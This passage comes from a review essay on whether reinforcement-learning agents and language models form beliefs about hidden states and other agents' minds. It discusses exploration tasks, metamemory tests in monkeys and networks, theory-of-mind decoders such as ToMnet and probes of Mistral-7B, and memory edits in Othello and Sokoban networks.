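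They studied tasks with two episodes, one for exploring and one for earning reward. In one grid world, four coloured buses each led to a different corner, and the destinations changed from problem to problem. The agent's goal was in one of the corners, and it lost 0.1 reward for every step before it arrived. It could learn the routes during the exploration episode by riding the buses or, in another version, by touching a map. In a three-dimensional task, the agent had to walk round a barrier to read a sign showing which colour of object to collect. It gained 1 reward for collecting the right object and lost 1 for collecting the wrong one.

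E-RL², one of the comparison agents, is a recurrent agent that learns both to look for information and to act from the final reward. In the bus tasks, it earned no more after a million steps than an agent that could not explore. In the sign task, the agents that learned everything from the final reward never learned to read the sign and avoided all the objects, so their return was close to zero. In a cooking task, which required finding ingredients in closed fridges, E-RL² checked the fridges only some of the time and earned 3.8 times less than DREAM, the researchers' own method. Each result is an average over three training runs.

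DREAM breaks the circle by training two policies separately. During training, every problem has a label, and an encoder turns the label into a short code $z$ that keeps only what helps with the task. One policy learns to act with $z$ supplied, so it learns to use the information before anyone has to find it. The other policy explores, and its reward at each step is

$$\log q(z \mid \tau_{t+1}) - \log q(z \mid \tau_t) - c$$

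where $\tau_t$ is the record of exploration so far, $q$ is a decoder that predicts $z$ from that record, and $c$ is a small cost per step. The explorer is rewarded for making the decoder surer of the right answer. It learned to ride the useful buses, touch the map, check every fridge and read the sign.

DREAM's exploration is poor evidence that the agent values information because of its own uncertainty, since the designers measure the uncertainty with the decoder and reward the agent for reducing it. A fixed tour would also be enough in these tasks, because every problem starts with the same uncertainty and every answer is correct. The buses allow a sharper test because they always go to four different corners, so the first three rides reveal the fourth destination. An agent that keeps track of what it has learned has no reason to take the last ride, but an agent following a fixed tour would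 still take it.

The same experiments show that an agent can have an exact belief and still not seek information. Liu and colleagues calculated the best possible result for Thompson sampling, which draws one possible problem from the posterior and acts as if it were the real one. Even with the true posterior and an optimal policy for every problem, the method never reads the map, because the best policy when the routes are known is just to ride the right bus. An agent's failure to seek information is therefore not evidence that it lacks a belief.

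*Information self-locking* is a related problem in language-model agents. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) divides an agent's behaviour into choosing actions that bring evidence and updating its understanding with the result. The paper uses "belief" mainly as a way to analyse behaviour, so the division does not imply that the agent stores probabilities. In the Tiger problem, an agent that listened once and then opened a door at random would gather evidence without using it, and its average reward would be −46. The reward-only agent in the oracle bandit behaved more like this agent than like an ideal observer, since it learned to ask but used the answer inconsistently.

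### Imitating a planner that gathers information

An agent can also learn to gather information by copying another system that does so. In *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents*, Christoffersen, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to imitate a belief-space planner, which maintains an explicit belief and plans actions that will change it. In their Scavenger task, a simulated robot starts in a building with three to six rooms and three floor markers (a circle, a square and a triangle). A hint in one of several possible places shows which marker is correct. The robot has to find the hint, go to that marker and make a guess, without hitting a wall.

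The planner represents the possible hint locations with particles. It assumes that the hint is in the most likely place, plans a route there, and replans if the hint isn't there. The researchers ran the planner in a simulator and trained a policy with an LSTM memory to predict the planner's next action from camera-like images. They also added the policy's own successful runs to the training data if these were short enough compared with the planner's.

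The imitating policy succeeded in more than 90% of episodes. Agents trained on reward with PPO succeeded in at most 5%, despite having more simulator steps. One of the PPO agents found the hint nearly 100% of the time but then failed to use it. Before it found the hint, its reward increased as it approached the nearest unsearched location, so the researchers were rewarding the search itself. This agent clearly sought information without using it, although each method had only one training run.

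Christoffersen and colleagues write that their policy learns to delay an irreversible action until it has the necessary information, "without an explicit belief estimator". The behaviour fits this description but does not show that the policy learned what the information was worth. The planner's examples never include a guess made before the hint, and the task counts such a guess as a failure even if it names the correct marker, so a policy could just learn to search until a hint appears. Because the hint is always true, the correct probability of the true marker rises from one third to one in a single step, and the policy never has to weigh one hint against another.

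To search efficiently, the policy must remember which places it has already checked, as well as whether it has seen the hint. Its success rate fell from more than 90% in buildings like those in training to 80% with eight rooms, 50% with twelve and 36% with eighteen. The abstract's claim of more than 75% success in larger buildings therefore holds only for the eight-room ones. Forgetting which places it had searched could explain the decline, but larger buildings also require longer routes and have more walls for the robot to hit.

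One way to test for a habit would be to show the robot the correct marker at the start. A robot that searched because it was uncertain would go straight to the marker, while one that had copied the sequence of actions might look for the hint first. Looking for the hint would not be conclusive evidence of a habit, because a network can also fail on an unfamiliar start for other reasons.

A network trained by imitation can still track uncertainty. Suppose it copies an expert in the Tiger problem that listens until it has heard the tiger behind one door two more times than behind the other. To stop when the expert does, the network must remember the current difference between the two counts. It would then track the evidence without having learned from reward that evidence is valuable. What the network must remember depends on the expert's behaviour, and a noisy task requires it to remember much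 more than a task with a hint that is always true.

### Animals that decline difficult tests

Researchers who study animals have argued over the same question for decades. *Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory* (Yamato, Suzuki and Arita, 2022) describes an experimental design that it traces to Hampton. A monkey sees an image and, after a delay, has to pick it out from several. On some trials it can decline the test for a smaller but certain reward, and on others it has to take the test. If the monkey can tell when it has forgotten the image, it should decline the test on those trials, and so be more accurate on the tests it chooses to take than on the ones it is forced to take.

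*Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a study of information seeking in an arctic fox, reports that Hampton's monkeys were less accurate and declined more tests after longer delays. Yamato and colleagues report that one of the two monkeys met all of Hampton's criteria.

A monkey could also learn from reward when to decline a memory test, without tracking its uncertainty. Suppose it is right 90% of the time after short delays and 50% of the time after long ones, with equal numbers of each. A correct answer earns 1 and declining earns 0.6. Taking a long-delay test then earns 0.5 on average, less than declining, so the monkey could learn to decline all of them. Its accuracy would be 90% on tests it chose to take and 70% on tests it could not decline, although it had never checked its memory. Giving food for declining makes this explanation harder to rule out, because declining becomes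 attractive in itself.

Comparing chosen and forced tests therefore works only if the tests are otherwise the same. Yamato and colleagues provide an example in artificial neural networks. They had networks remember one of five patterns through a delay filled with blank inputs, and used simulated evolution over 1,000 generations to select the ones that earned the most. A correct answer earned 1 and declining earned 0.3. At a delay of 40, the network they analysed had these results:

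| Tests | Accuracy across the five patterns |
|---|---|
| Forced | 34–36% |
| Chosen | 76–84% |
| Declined, if the network had answered anyway | 18–22% |

The difference appeared for every pattern at the same delay, so neither the pattern nor the delay could explain it. If the network had taken the tests it declined, it would have done about as well as by guessing among five patterns.

By inspecting the network, the researchers also found how it decided. It stored the pattern in the signs of five connection weights, which noise gradually pushed towards negative values. When the network had to choose, a constant input passed through these weights to a single unit. A positive total meant that the memory was still there, and a negative one made the network decline. The decision therefore depended on the stored memory, but it required only a yes-or-no signal, not a probability for each pattern.

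Only one of ten evolutionary runs met the researchers' strictest criterion, that a network represent the state of its own memory. Networks in their earlier work had passed the behavioural test in other ways, some by declining when a pattern was hard to remember and others by detecting any disturbance in the network. The researchers had also directly trained the networks to decline when no pattern had appeared, by giving them the full reward for doing so.

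Animal researchers use two further controls that could help with artificial agents. Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, changed the test to see whether monkeys' behaviour carried over, in response to the criticism that long training on one kind of test teaches them which trials to decline. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a review, reports that in such tests monkeys tended to decline more often after longer delays or when they had seen no image to remember. The second control compares judgements made before the test appears with those made while it is in view. Hampton (2019) notes that monkeys' judgements improve their accuracy more when the test is in view, which suggests that the test itself provides useful cues.

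Each of these controls has a counterpart in the Tiger problem:

| Control | Rival explanation | Version for a Tiger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Compare forced answers on otherwise identical tests | The agent responds to difficulty or elapsed time | Interrupt the agent after exactly two sounds and make it name a door |
| Give no separate reward for declining or looking | The response is attractive in itself | Pay only for opening the right door |
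| Introduce a new cause of uncertainty without retraining | The agent has learned a response to familiar trials | Replace one sound with static that favours neither side |
| Ask for the decision before the test appears | The current input reveals the difficulty | Add a silent step before the agent chooses whether to listen again |

The first control most clearly distinguishes a belief from a count. After two sounds, an agent that waits for a lead of two would open a door if the sounds agreed and keep listening if they didn't. It would name the correct door 97% of the time in the first case and 50% of the time in the second. An agent that always listens five times would keep listening in both cases. This comparison would work in the bus, sign and hint tasks only if their answers were noisy, because their evidence otherwise never conflicts.

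## Do agents represent what other agents believe?

In the tasks so far, the hidden state was a fact about the agent's surroundings, such as which door the tiger was behind. When several agents share an environment, the hidden state also includes what the other agents believe. For example, a poker player deciding whether to bluff has to consider what the opponent believes about the player's hidden cards. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others a theory of mind.

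### Beliefs about beliefs

Moreno, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain how this fits the theory of belief states. If the other agents keep the same policies, one agent can treat them as part of its environment, and the game becomes an ordinary POMDP from its point of view. What the others know is then part of the hidden state. With $S$ for the state of the world and $H_i$ for the history of agent $i$, the definitions are

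$$B^0_i = P(S \mid H_i), \qquad B^{l}_i = P\big(B^{\,l-1}_j \mid H_i\big) \quad \text{for } l \geq 1$$

$B^0_i$ is agent $i$'s ordinary belief about the world. $B^1_i$ is a first-order belief, a probability distribution over what agent $j$ believes about the world. A second-order belief is about agent $j$'s first-order belief, and the nesting can continue without limit. *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025) counts the order of a question in the same way, by the number of nested beliefs. "Where does Anne think the ball is?" is a first-order question, and "Where does Sally think that Anne thinks it is?" is a second-order one.

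A first-order belief is a distribution over distributions, so it can contain much more than a guess about what the other agent thinks. Moreno and colleagues illustrate this with a two-player Tiger game. One player, the listener, can open a door or wait. Each time it waits, there is a 50% chance that the tiger growls and reveals its door. The other, a bystander further away, can hear whether the tiger growled but not from which door. Each round, the bystander earns a point for predicting whether the listener will open a door or wait.

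| What the bystander hears | Probability the listener gives to "left" | Average of this probability |
|---|---|---|
| A growl | 1 or 0, equally likely | 0.5 |
| Silence | 0.5, for certain | 0.5 |

The listener will open a door after a growl and listen again after silence. A bystander that stored only the average could not predict which the listener will do, because the average is the same in both cases. A decoder that output only this average would also miss the difference, just as a decoder that outputs one position misses the two identical corridors.

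### Why false beliefs are the test

The Sally-Anne task is the classic test of theory of mind. Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves. Anne then moves the ball to a box, and the person taking the test has to say where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, even though the ball is now in the box.

Testing whether an observer represents another agent's beliefs requires cases where those beliefs are false. Suppose an object is in one of two boxes, and a researcher wants to decode from the observer's memory where the other agent believes it is. In 80% of episodes the other agent has seen everything, so its belief is true. In the remaining 20%, the object has moved without the agent seeing it, so its belief is false. A decoder that reports the object's true location will be right 80% of the time, although it uses no information about the other agent. All its errors occur in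 the false-belief episodes, so only those episodes can show that it is reporting the object's location rather than the agent's belief.

Testing on false beliefs alone would not be enough either, because a decoder trained on them could learn to name whichever box is empty. The true beliefs also have to include cases where the object moves while the other agent is watching:

| Episode | Other agent's belief | Decoder that reports the true location | Decoder that reports the first location |
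|---|---|---|---|
| Object stays in A | A | right | right |
| Object moves from A to B in view | B | right | wrong |
| Object moves from A to B out of view | A | wrong | right |

If the object moved only when the other agent wasn't looking, a decoder could always report that agent's belief correctly by giving the object's first location. If every episode has one move and the other agent sees half of them, always giving the first location is right 50% of the time, as is always giving the final location. The right answer then depends on what the other agent saw. Even so, a flexible decoder could work out the belief from a record of just the two locations and whether the other agent was watching.

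### An observer network that predicts other agents

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network called ToMnet to predict what agents in grid worlds would do from their past behaviour. Its input included the whole grid and every action, but not the agents' memory, rewards or field of view. One part of the network summarised how an agent had behaved in earlier episodes, another summarised the current episode, and a third made predictions from both summaries.

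Their first experiment had exact answers. Each agent chose among five actions with fixed probabilities, which the researchers drew from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter $\alpha$. An ideal observer that has seen an agent take the same action $n$ times in a row expects it again with probability

$$\frac{\alpha + n}{5\alpha + n}$$

When $\alpha$ is 0.01, agents are nearly deterministic, and one observation raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.96. When $\alpha$ is 3, it rises only to 0.25. ToMnet's predictions came close to the ideal observer's for the kind of agent it had trained on. This is good evidence that it learned approximately correct probabilities, but about other agents' habits rather than their beliefs.

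The agents in the false-belief experiment had recurrent memory and saw only a 5-by-5 block of cells around them. Each preferred one of four objects but had to visit a subgoal first. When it reached the subgoal, the objects had a 10% chance of swapping places. The researchers trained ToMnet on 40 of these agents and tested it on 40 others.

In the test episodes, an agent passed its preferred object on the way to the subgoal, and the objects were sometimes swapped. If the object's old location was within two cells of the agent, the agent saw the change and became much less likely to turn back. If it was further away, the agent's next move did not change. ToMnet's input showed every swap, yet its predictions followed the same pattern. An observer that used only the true locations would have expected the agent to respond to both near and distant swaps.

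But an agent's view was a fixed block of cells, so what it could see always depended on distance. ToMnet might have learned only that distant changes have less effect on agents' next moves. This is compatible with its predictions, in which the effect of a swap declined gradually with distance instead of stopping at the edge of the agent's view. When ToMnet trained on agents with different fields of view, it inferred each agent's range from its past behaviour, but a distance rule could also include a range for each agent. A test in which a screen blocked the agent's view of a nearby swap would distinguish between the two explanations.

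A paper in the proceedings of the 2025 workshop *Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* makes a more general criticism. It tested a variant called ToMnet-N and attributed the variant's success mainly to patterns in the training data, about 10% of which were false-belief scenarios. Rabinowitz and colleagues have a partial answer for the original network, which gave qualitatively the same results when trained without any swaps. It therefore had not memorised how agents respond to swaps, but it could still have learned the distance rule from other behaviour.

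The researchers also trained ToMnet to predict beliefs directly. They gave each agent an extra output that gave a probability for every possible location of each object, and ToMnet learned to predict this distribution, rather than a single label, from the agent's movements. It correctly predicted that agents with a narrower view would report more false beliefs. However, the reports it learned to predict were themselves a network's output, and they did not influence the agent's actions. Rabinowitz and colleagues also point out that this method requires access to other agents' beliefs during training, which would be hard to obtain outside a simulation.

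### Agents that respond to what another agent can see

*Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2019) trained agents that had to act on another agent's point of view, whereas ToMnet only observed other agents. The task imitates an experiment in which a subordinate chimpanzee took food that a dominant one could not see. The simulated subordinate earned 1,000 points for eating food outside the dominant's field of view, lost 1,000 for eating food inside it, and lost 0.1 points per step. The dominant did not learn. To solve the task, the subordinate had to combine the dominant's position, the direction it faced and the position of the food.

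The best agents saw and moved relative to their own position and heading. They took the food in 93.38% of cases where this was safe and left it alone in 99.3% of cases where it was not. The researchers then trained linear decoders on the raw input and each layer of the network to predict whether the dominant could see the food. Accuracy rose through the network, peaked around the middle layers and the recurrent memory, and fell slightly near the output. The network therefore made this information easier to decode than it was in the raw input, but the researchers did not report the same comparison for an untrained network.

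A network that can easily compute what the dominant sees does not necessarily learn to act on it. When Labash and colleagues trained networks only to compute this, those given a fixed, map-like view reached over 90% accuracy after four passes through the data, while those given an agent-centred view reached about 83% after 20. Yet agents with the map-like view learned the full task less well, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of turning the map into movements.

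The decoder recovers a yes/no label for whether the dominant agent can see the food, and the dominant agent never has a false belief. Geometry alone also determines the label. If a lamp replaced the dominant agent and food in its beam were poisonous, the inputs, rewards and trained network could all be exactly the same, but nobody would say that the network represented the lamp's beliefs. Labash and colleagues describe their agents' skill as "level 0" perspective taking, below the simplest level in studies of humans, because children and chimpanzees pass such tests without training on them.

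### Agents with explicit beliefs about others

Moreno and colleagues built nested beliefs into their agents instead of looking for them afterwards. A recurrent network processes the agent's history, and a generative model turns the network's memory into sampled states. Ten of these can represent an ordinary belief. A first-order belief needs ten groups of ten, or 100 states, and a second-order belief needs 1,000.

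During training, the agent can look back at what the other agent observed. It feeds those observations into its own network to generate a belief, then learns to predict that belief from its own history alone. It therefore predicts what it would have believed in the other agent's place. The prediction could be wrong if the other agent interpreted the same evidence differently, for instance because it thought its hearing was less reliable.

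In the two-player Tiger game, the bystander learned to predict the listener's actions when its model trained on groups of ten samples, but not when it trained on one sample at a time. A single sample is "left" half the time whether or not the tiger growled, but ten samples are all "left" with probability 0.5 after a growl and only about 0.001 after silence. The same was true in a three-player version that required second-order beliefs. The correct beliefs in this game are easy to calculate, so the game clearly tests whether an agent can distinguish knowledge from ignorance. It does not test false beliefs, because the listener is either right or undecided.

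The researchers also used a larger game, *Running with Scissors*, in which two players collect rocks, paper and scissors without seeing what the other has collected. Agents with belief models earned more than agents trained only on reward. Agents with first-order beliefs also beat agents with ordinary beliefs about the hidden collections, but this advantage disappeared when the first-order agents trained on single samples. Both versions of the first-order agents learned from the other player's history, so extra training data alone can't explain the advantage.

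For the reward-only agents, the researchers trained the same kind of belief model on the memory but stopped it from changing that memory, so it acted as a decoder. Across agent types, agents with more accurate models of the hidden collections tended to earn more. This correlation does not show that an agent trained on reward alone forms beliefs about the other player's beliefs.

The card game Hanabi allows a different solution, because its players cooperate and can agree on how to interpret each other's actions. Players see everyone's cards except their own, and give each other hints about colours and numbers so that the team can play the cards in order. In *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Foerster, Song and colleagues avoid nested beliefs by computing a single public belief, which is the probability of each possible set of hidden cards given only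 what all the players know. Every player can therefore compute the same public belief.

At each turn, the system chooses a public plan, $\hat\pi$, that specifies an action for every set of cards the acting player might see. That player applies the plan to the cards it actually sees. When the others observe its action $u$, they rule out every possibility $f$ for which the plan would have led to a different action:

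$$P(f \mid u, B, \hat\pi) \propto \mathbf{1}[\hat\pi(f) = u]\; B(f)$$

The factor $\mathbf{1}[\hat\pi(f)=u]$ is 1 if the plan $\hat\pi$ maps $f$ to the action $u$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose Bob's newest card is playable with public probability 0.3, and he also holds a red card. If, under the plan, Alice hints "red" only when the newest card is playable, her hint raises the probability to 1. Bob learns this from her choice of hint, and he also learns which of his cards are red. The trained system developed a similar convention. After a hint of "red" or "yellow", the other player played its newest card next more than 80% of the time.

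In two-player games, the system averaged 24.174 points out of 25, compared with 23.919 for the better of two LSTM agents. It played perfectly in 58.6% of games, compared with 47.5% for that agent. About 40% of the information in its beliefs came from conventions rather than the literal hints and card counts. The beliefs are approximate because two players can have $6.2 \times 10^{13}$ combinations of hands, so the system stores separate probabilities for each card. But their meaning is clear from how the system computes them, and nobody has to train a decoder to find them.

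The method requires all the players to know the plan. Every change to the public belief happens in front of everyone, so no player misses one the way Sally does when she leaves the room. The score therefore shows the benefit of reasoning about why a teammate acted, but not that the agents can track a teammate's mistaken belief. It is also unclear whether the LSTM agents had learned anything equivalent, because Foerster and colleagues compared the agents' scores, not the contents of their memory.

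### Characters in stories

Language models can take the Sally-Anne test in words. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for characters' beliefs in the activations of Mistral-7B, a small model by today's standards. In one of their stories, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or does not. The researchers added a statement about the milk and trained linear decoders to predict whether it was true and whether Noor would believe it:

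| Noor sees the swap | Statement about the pitcher | True | Noor believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | almond milk | yes | yes |
| yes | oat milk | no | no |
| no | almond milk | yes | no |
| no | oat milk | no | yes |

This design controls for both shortcuts. The milk changes in every story, and a decoder that reports only whether the statement is true is right about Noor's belief half the time. The researchers trained a separate decoder on each attention head, a part of the model that passes information between positions in the text. Over 100 random splits of the data, the best head gave 97.8% accuracy for the truth of the statement and 78.3% for the character's belief. Most heads did no better than chance on the belief.

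The figure of 78.3% is only slightly above the accuracy possible without a representation of Noor's belief. Suppose a head's activations contained just two separate facts: whether the statement was true and whether Noor saw the swap. No straight boundary could sort all four rows of the table correctly by Noor's belief, but one could sort three of them, which would give 75%. Zhu and colleagues tested their ten best heads against that baseline, and all ten were significantly above it. But they had selected these ten from about 1,000 heads, so selection could explain some of the small excess.

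They also trained a decoder to identify which of the four combinations a story and statement belonged to. The decoder for the best head was right 79.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A linear decoder could in principle identify every combination from the two facts separately, because each combination has its own answer, so this result does not show that the model had combined the facts into a belief.

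Mistral-7B's own answers mostly followed the true state. It was right in 95% of stories where the character's belief was true but only 33% where it was false. When the researchers pushed the activations in the direction that their four-way decoder associated with "the character believes this, but it is false", accuracy on false beliefs rose to 66%, while accuracy on true beliefs fell to 85%. Pushing them in random directions had almost no effect. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories it got right in both the true-belief and false-belief versions rose only from 37% to 38%.

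These directions clearly affected the answers, but they may have encoded "the character did not see it" instead of a belief. That would explain why the models got better at questions about false beliefs and worse at questions about true ones. Zhu and colleagues found that the directions responded strongly to the words describing what the character had noticed. A representation of belief would respond this way, but so would a simpler signal of what the character saw.

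The studies differ in what they recover and how they check it:

| Study | What it recovers about the other agent | False beliefs tested | Raw-input or untrained comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabinowitz and colleagues | predicted actions, and a distribution over object locations | yes | neither in the main experiments |
| Labash and colleagues | a yes/no label for what it sees | no | raw input only |
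| Moreno and colleagues | a distribution over its beliefs | not in the Tiger game | neither in the main experiments |
| Foerster and colleagues | a probability for each hidden card, given public information | no | not needed, as there is no decoder |
| Zhu and colleagues | a yes/no label for each statement | yes | neither |

The decoders in Zhu and colleagues output probabilities, but these express the decoder's confidence in its label. The stories don't establish how confident the character Noor should be. Testing an agent in a noisy task would be better, because a researcher could use the other agent's observations to calculate what it should believe.

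### Later work on language models

Other critics have focused on behaviour. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 solved about as many of Kosinski's forty newly written false-belief tasks as six-year-olds do. In one classic task, someone finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn. Ullman made the bag transparent in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), so the person could see the popcorn and would have no false belief. GPT-3.5 often missed the difference. It may have misunderstood beliefs, or it may have misunderstood transparency because it had learned about the world only from text.

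Leading models now match human performance on many theory-of-mind tests, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) compares reasoning models with others on altered versions of such tests and concludes that reasoning makes performance more robust. But good scores have more than one explanation. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) finds that models trained directly on example answers do well and generalise to other benchmarks, which suggests that the tests may not require explicit reasoning about mental states. Small models trained with reinforcement learning reached high accuracy while their written reasoning became meaningless.

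*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) trained yes/no decoders on the activations of models that process video of a two-dimensional grid world, and found that many attention heads carried information about the protagonist's belief. The paper suggests that the grid world's simplicity helps this information reach the final layers. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that the representation of others' beliefs improves with model size and instruction training, but changes with the wording of the prompt even when the wording should not matter. The representation of the true state is more stable. This sensitivity to wording is a reason to test decoders on new phrasings of the same story, because a decoder that has learned a particular phrase may fail on them.

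*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) proposes that the model uses the same slot in its activations for real and believed values, and keeps them apart by controlling which value goes there. The paper also finds that nested beliefs reuse the slot for first-order beliefs. On this account, a decoder can read the location "basket" from the slot, but it cannot tell from the slot alone whether the ball is in the basket or Sally only thinks it is.

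## Does the agent act on what the decoder reads?

A decoder reads an agent's memory through weights trained by a researcher, while the agent chooses actions through its own weights, so the two may rely on different parts of the memory. Suppose an agent in the Tiger problem stores each sound it hears in one group of units, and the number of "left" sounds minus the number of "right" sounds in another. To choose an action, the network recounts the stored sounds and ignores the stored difference. The agent behaves optimally, and a decoder can recover the exact posterior from the difference, but removing the difference would not change what the agent does.

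Ordinary training can leave unused information of this kind in an agent's memory. Decoders can recover beliefs even from random networks, and predicting reward can require details that don't affect an agent's actions, such as its position in the T-Maze. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that language-model agents in a grid world could act badly even when their activations contained the relevant information. When the agents reasoned in writing first, the gap between belief and action narrowed, but the decoded beliefs became less precise.

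A researcher has to change an agent's memory and see what it does to find out what the agent uses. Mikulik and colleagues' measure of output dissimilarity is a weaker test because it supplies the belief that fits the agent's actual history instead of a different belief.

### Three ways to change a memory

The simplest edit moves the memory along the decoder's direction. Suppose a logistic decoder reads the log-odds of "tiger on the left" as $\ell = w \cdot m + c$, where $m$ is the memory and $w$ the decoder's weights. The smallest change that makes the decoder report new log-odds $\ell'$ is

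$$m' = m + (\ell' - \ell)\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

If the agent acts on a belief stored in this direction, its next action should be the best one for the new probability. For example, subtracting 1.735 should have the same effect as removing one "left".

A researcher can also erase the decoded information by setting it to its average value after every history. In the Tiger problem the average log-odds are zero by symmetry, so erasure leaves a probability of 0.5. An agent that relies on this information should then keep listening for as long as the researcher repeats the erasure. If it still opens the correct doors at the usual times, it must be using something else. That could be a second copy of the belief, so the researcher should train a new decoder on the edited memories to check that the information is gone.

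A transplant replaces the whole memory with one recorded after a different history. If the memory is a belief state, the agent should then behave as if it held the other history's posterior, and swapping two memories with the same posterior, such as those after "left" and "left, right, left", should not change its behavior. The advantage over the other edits is that the network actually produced the transplanted memory. But the transplant also carries over everything else in that memory, such as the elapsed time, and an agent that only stored a list of sounds would pass the test too.

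### Changing confidence without changing the best guess

*Convex Is Back* (2025) describes the optimal Tiger policy as a threshold on the belief: the agent listens until one side is probable enough. With 85% accurate hearing and no fixed end, the threshold lies between 0.85 and 0.97. This gives exact predictions for an agent whose memory the researcher edits just before it acts:

| Probability of "left" before the edit | Probability after the edit | Predicted action | Predicted action after one more "left" |
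|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.97 (no edit) | open the right-hand door | – |
| 0.97 | 0.85 | listen | open the right-hand door |
| 0.97 | 0.5 | listen | listen |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | open the left-hand door | – |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | open the right-hand door | – |

The edit from 0.97 to 0.85 is the most informative. The best guess is "left" before and after, so an agent that acted only on its best guess would still open the door. The edits to 0.85 and 0.5 both lead to listening, but the agent should act differently after the next "left". If it doesn't, the edits may have suppressed door-opening without changing a belief.

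These predictions also hold for a memory that stores the lead instead of the probability. A researcher could distinguish the two using an agent that is told whether its hearing is 85% or 65% accurate. The researcher would find the edit that produces a probability of 0.97 in episodes with good hearing, then apply it in episodes with poor hearing. If the memory stores a probability, the agent should open the door. If it stores a lead of two, the agent should keep listening, because with poor hearing that lead gives a probability of only 0.78.

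### Edited boards in Othello

The best-known experiments of this kind changed a network's record of a board game. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict legal moves in Othello, a game in which each move turns over some of the opponent's discs. The network received only lists of moves, never the board. After it was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. A small neural network used as a decoder misread as few as 1.7% of the tiles, compared with about 26% when applied to an untrained network.

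To change the colour of one disc, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in small steps until the decoder output the new colour. They repeated this in every layer from the fourth onwards, because a later layer could undo a single edit by drawing on activations from earlier moves. They then compared the $N$ legal moves on the changed board with the network's $N$ most probable moves, counting both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it left out. Over 1,000 test cases, the edited network made 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 for its predictions without the edit. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

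Li and colleagues could not read the board well with a linear decoder and concluded that the network stored it nonlinearly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the labels caused the difficulty. The network represents discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. With these labels, a linear decoder's accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. Adding a single vector in each layer then changed a disc's owner with 0.10 errors on average. An edit can therefore fail because the researcher has misdescribed the hidden state, even if the network uses the information.

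Nanda and colleagues also "erased" discs, which meant making the tile empty rather than removing information about it. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete correct board, which complicates the account of how the network uses the board. Edits to the board still worked in 1,000 late positions, with 0.112 errors, so the researchers suggest that the network has several ways of finding legal moves and that only some of them need the whole board.

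These edits did not test confidence, because the list of moves determines the Othello board exactly. An ideal observer is always certain of the board, and each edit replaced one board held with certainty with another.

### Edited plans in Sokoban

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, edited the memory of a recurrent agent trained on reward. The agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. Each of its three recurrent layers has 32 numbers for every square. Linear decoders used these numbers to predict whether the agent would later step onto the square, and from which direction, and whether it would push a box off the square, and in which direction.

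The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. At every step they added the decoder's vector for "never" to the squares on that route. They also added a direction vector where the long route began, until the agent had made that move. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random vectors of similar size. The success rates over 200 levels of each kind were:

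| Edited layer | Agent's route, decoder's vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, decoder's vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between sets. The decoder's vectors still did much better, and the agent had to complete most of the long route without further guidance. This is good evidence that the agent acts on what the decoder reads. But Bush and colleagues had trained the decoder to predict the agent's future moves, so it was likely to find vectors that influence those moves. A decoder trained to predict a hidden fact lacks this advantage. The agent also sees the whole board in Sokoban, so these edits changed its plans rather than probabilities it assigned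 to hidden facts.

*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) combines a transplant with something close to erasure. Recurrent agents typically took about 250 steps to settle into their final behaviour. Starting them with a memory that had already settled reduced this to about 50. Randomising only the dimensions of this memory that an earlier correlation analysis had ranked highest brought it back to about 250. The agents therefore used the information in those dimensions. But randomising a belief, unlike erasing it, can leave the agent confident of something false. In the Tiger problem, an agent with a random belief might open the wrong door, while one with an erased belief should listen.

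### Graded edits in transformers

No known study from 2025 or 2026 edits a graded belief in a recurrent agent trained on reward and compares the agent's next action with the Bayes-optimal one. The closest experiments use transformers, and most of them compare predictions rather than actions.

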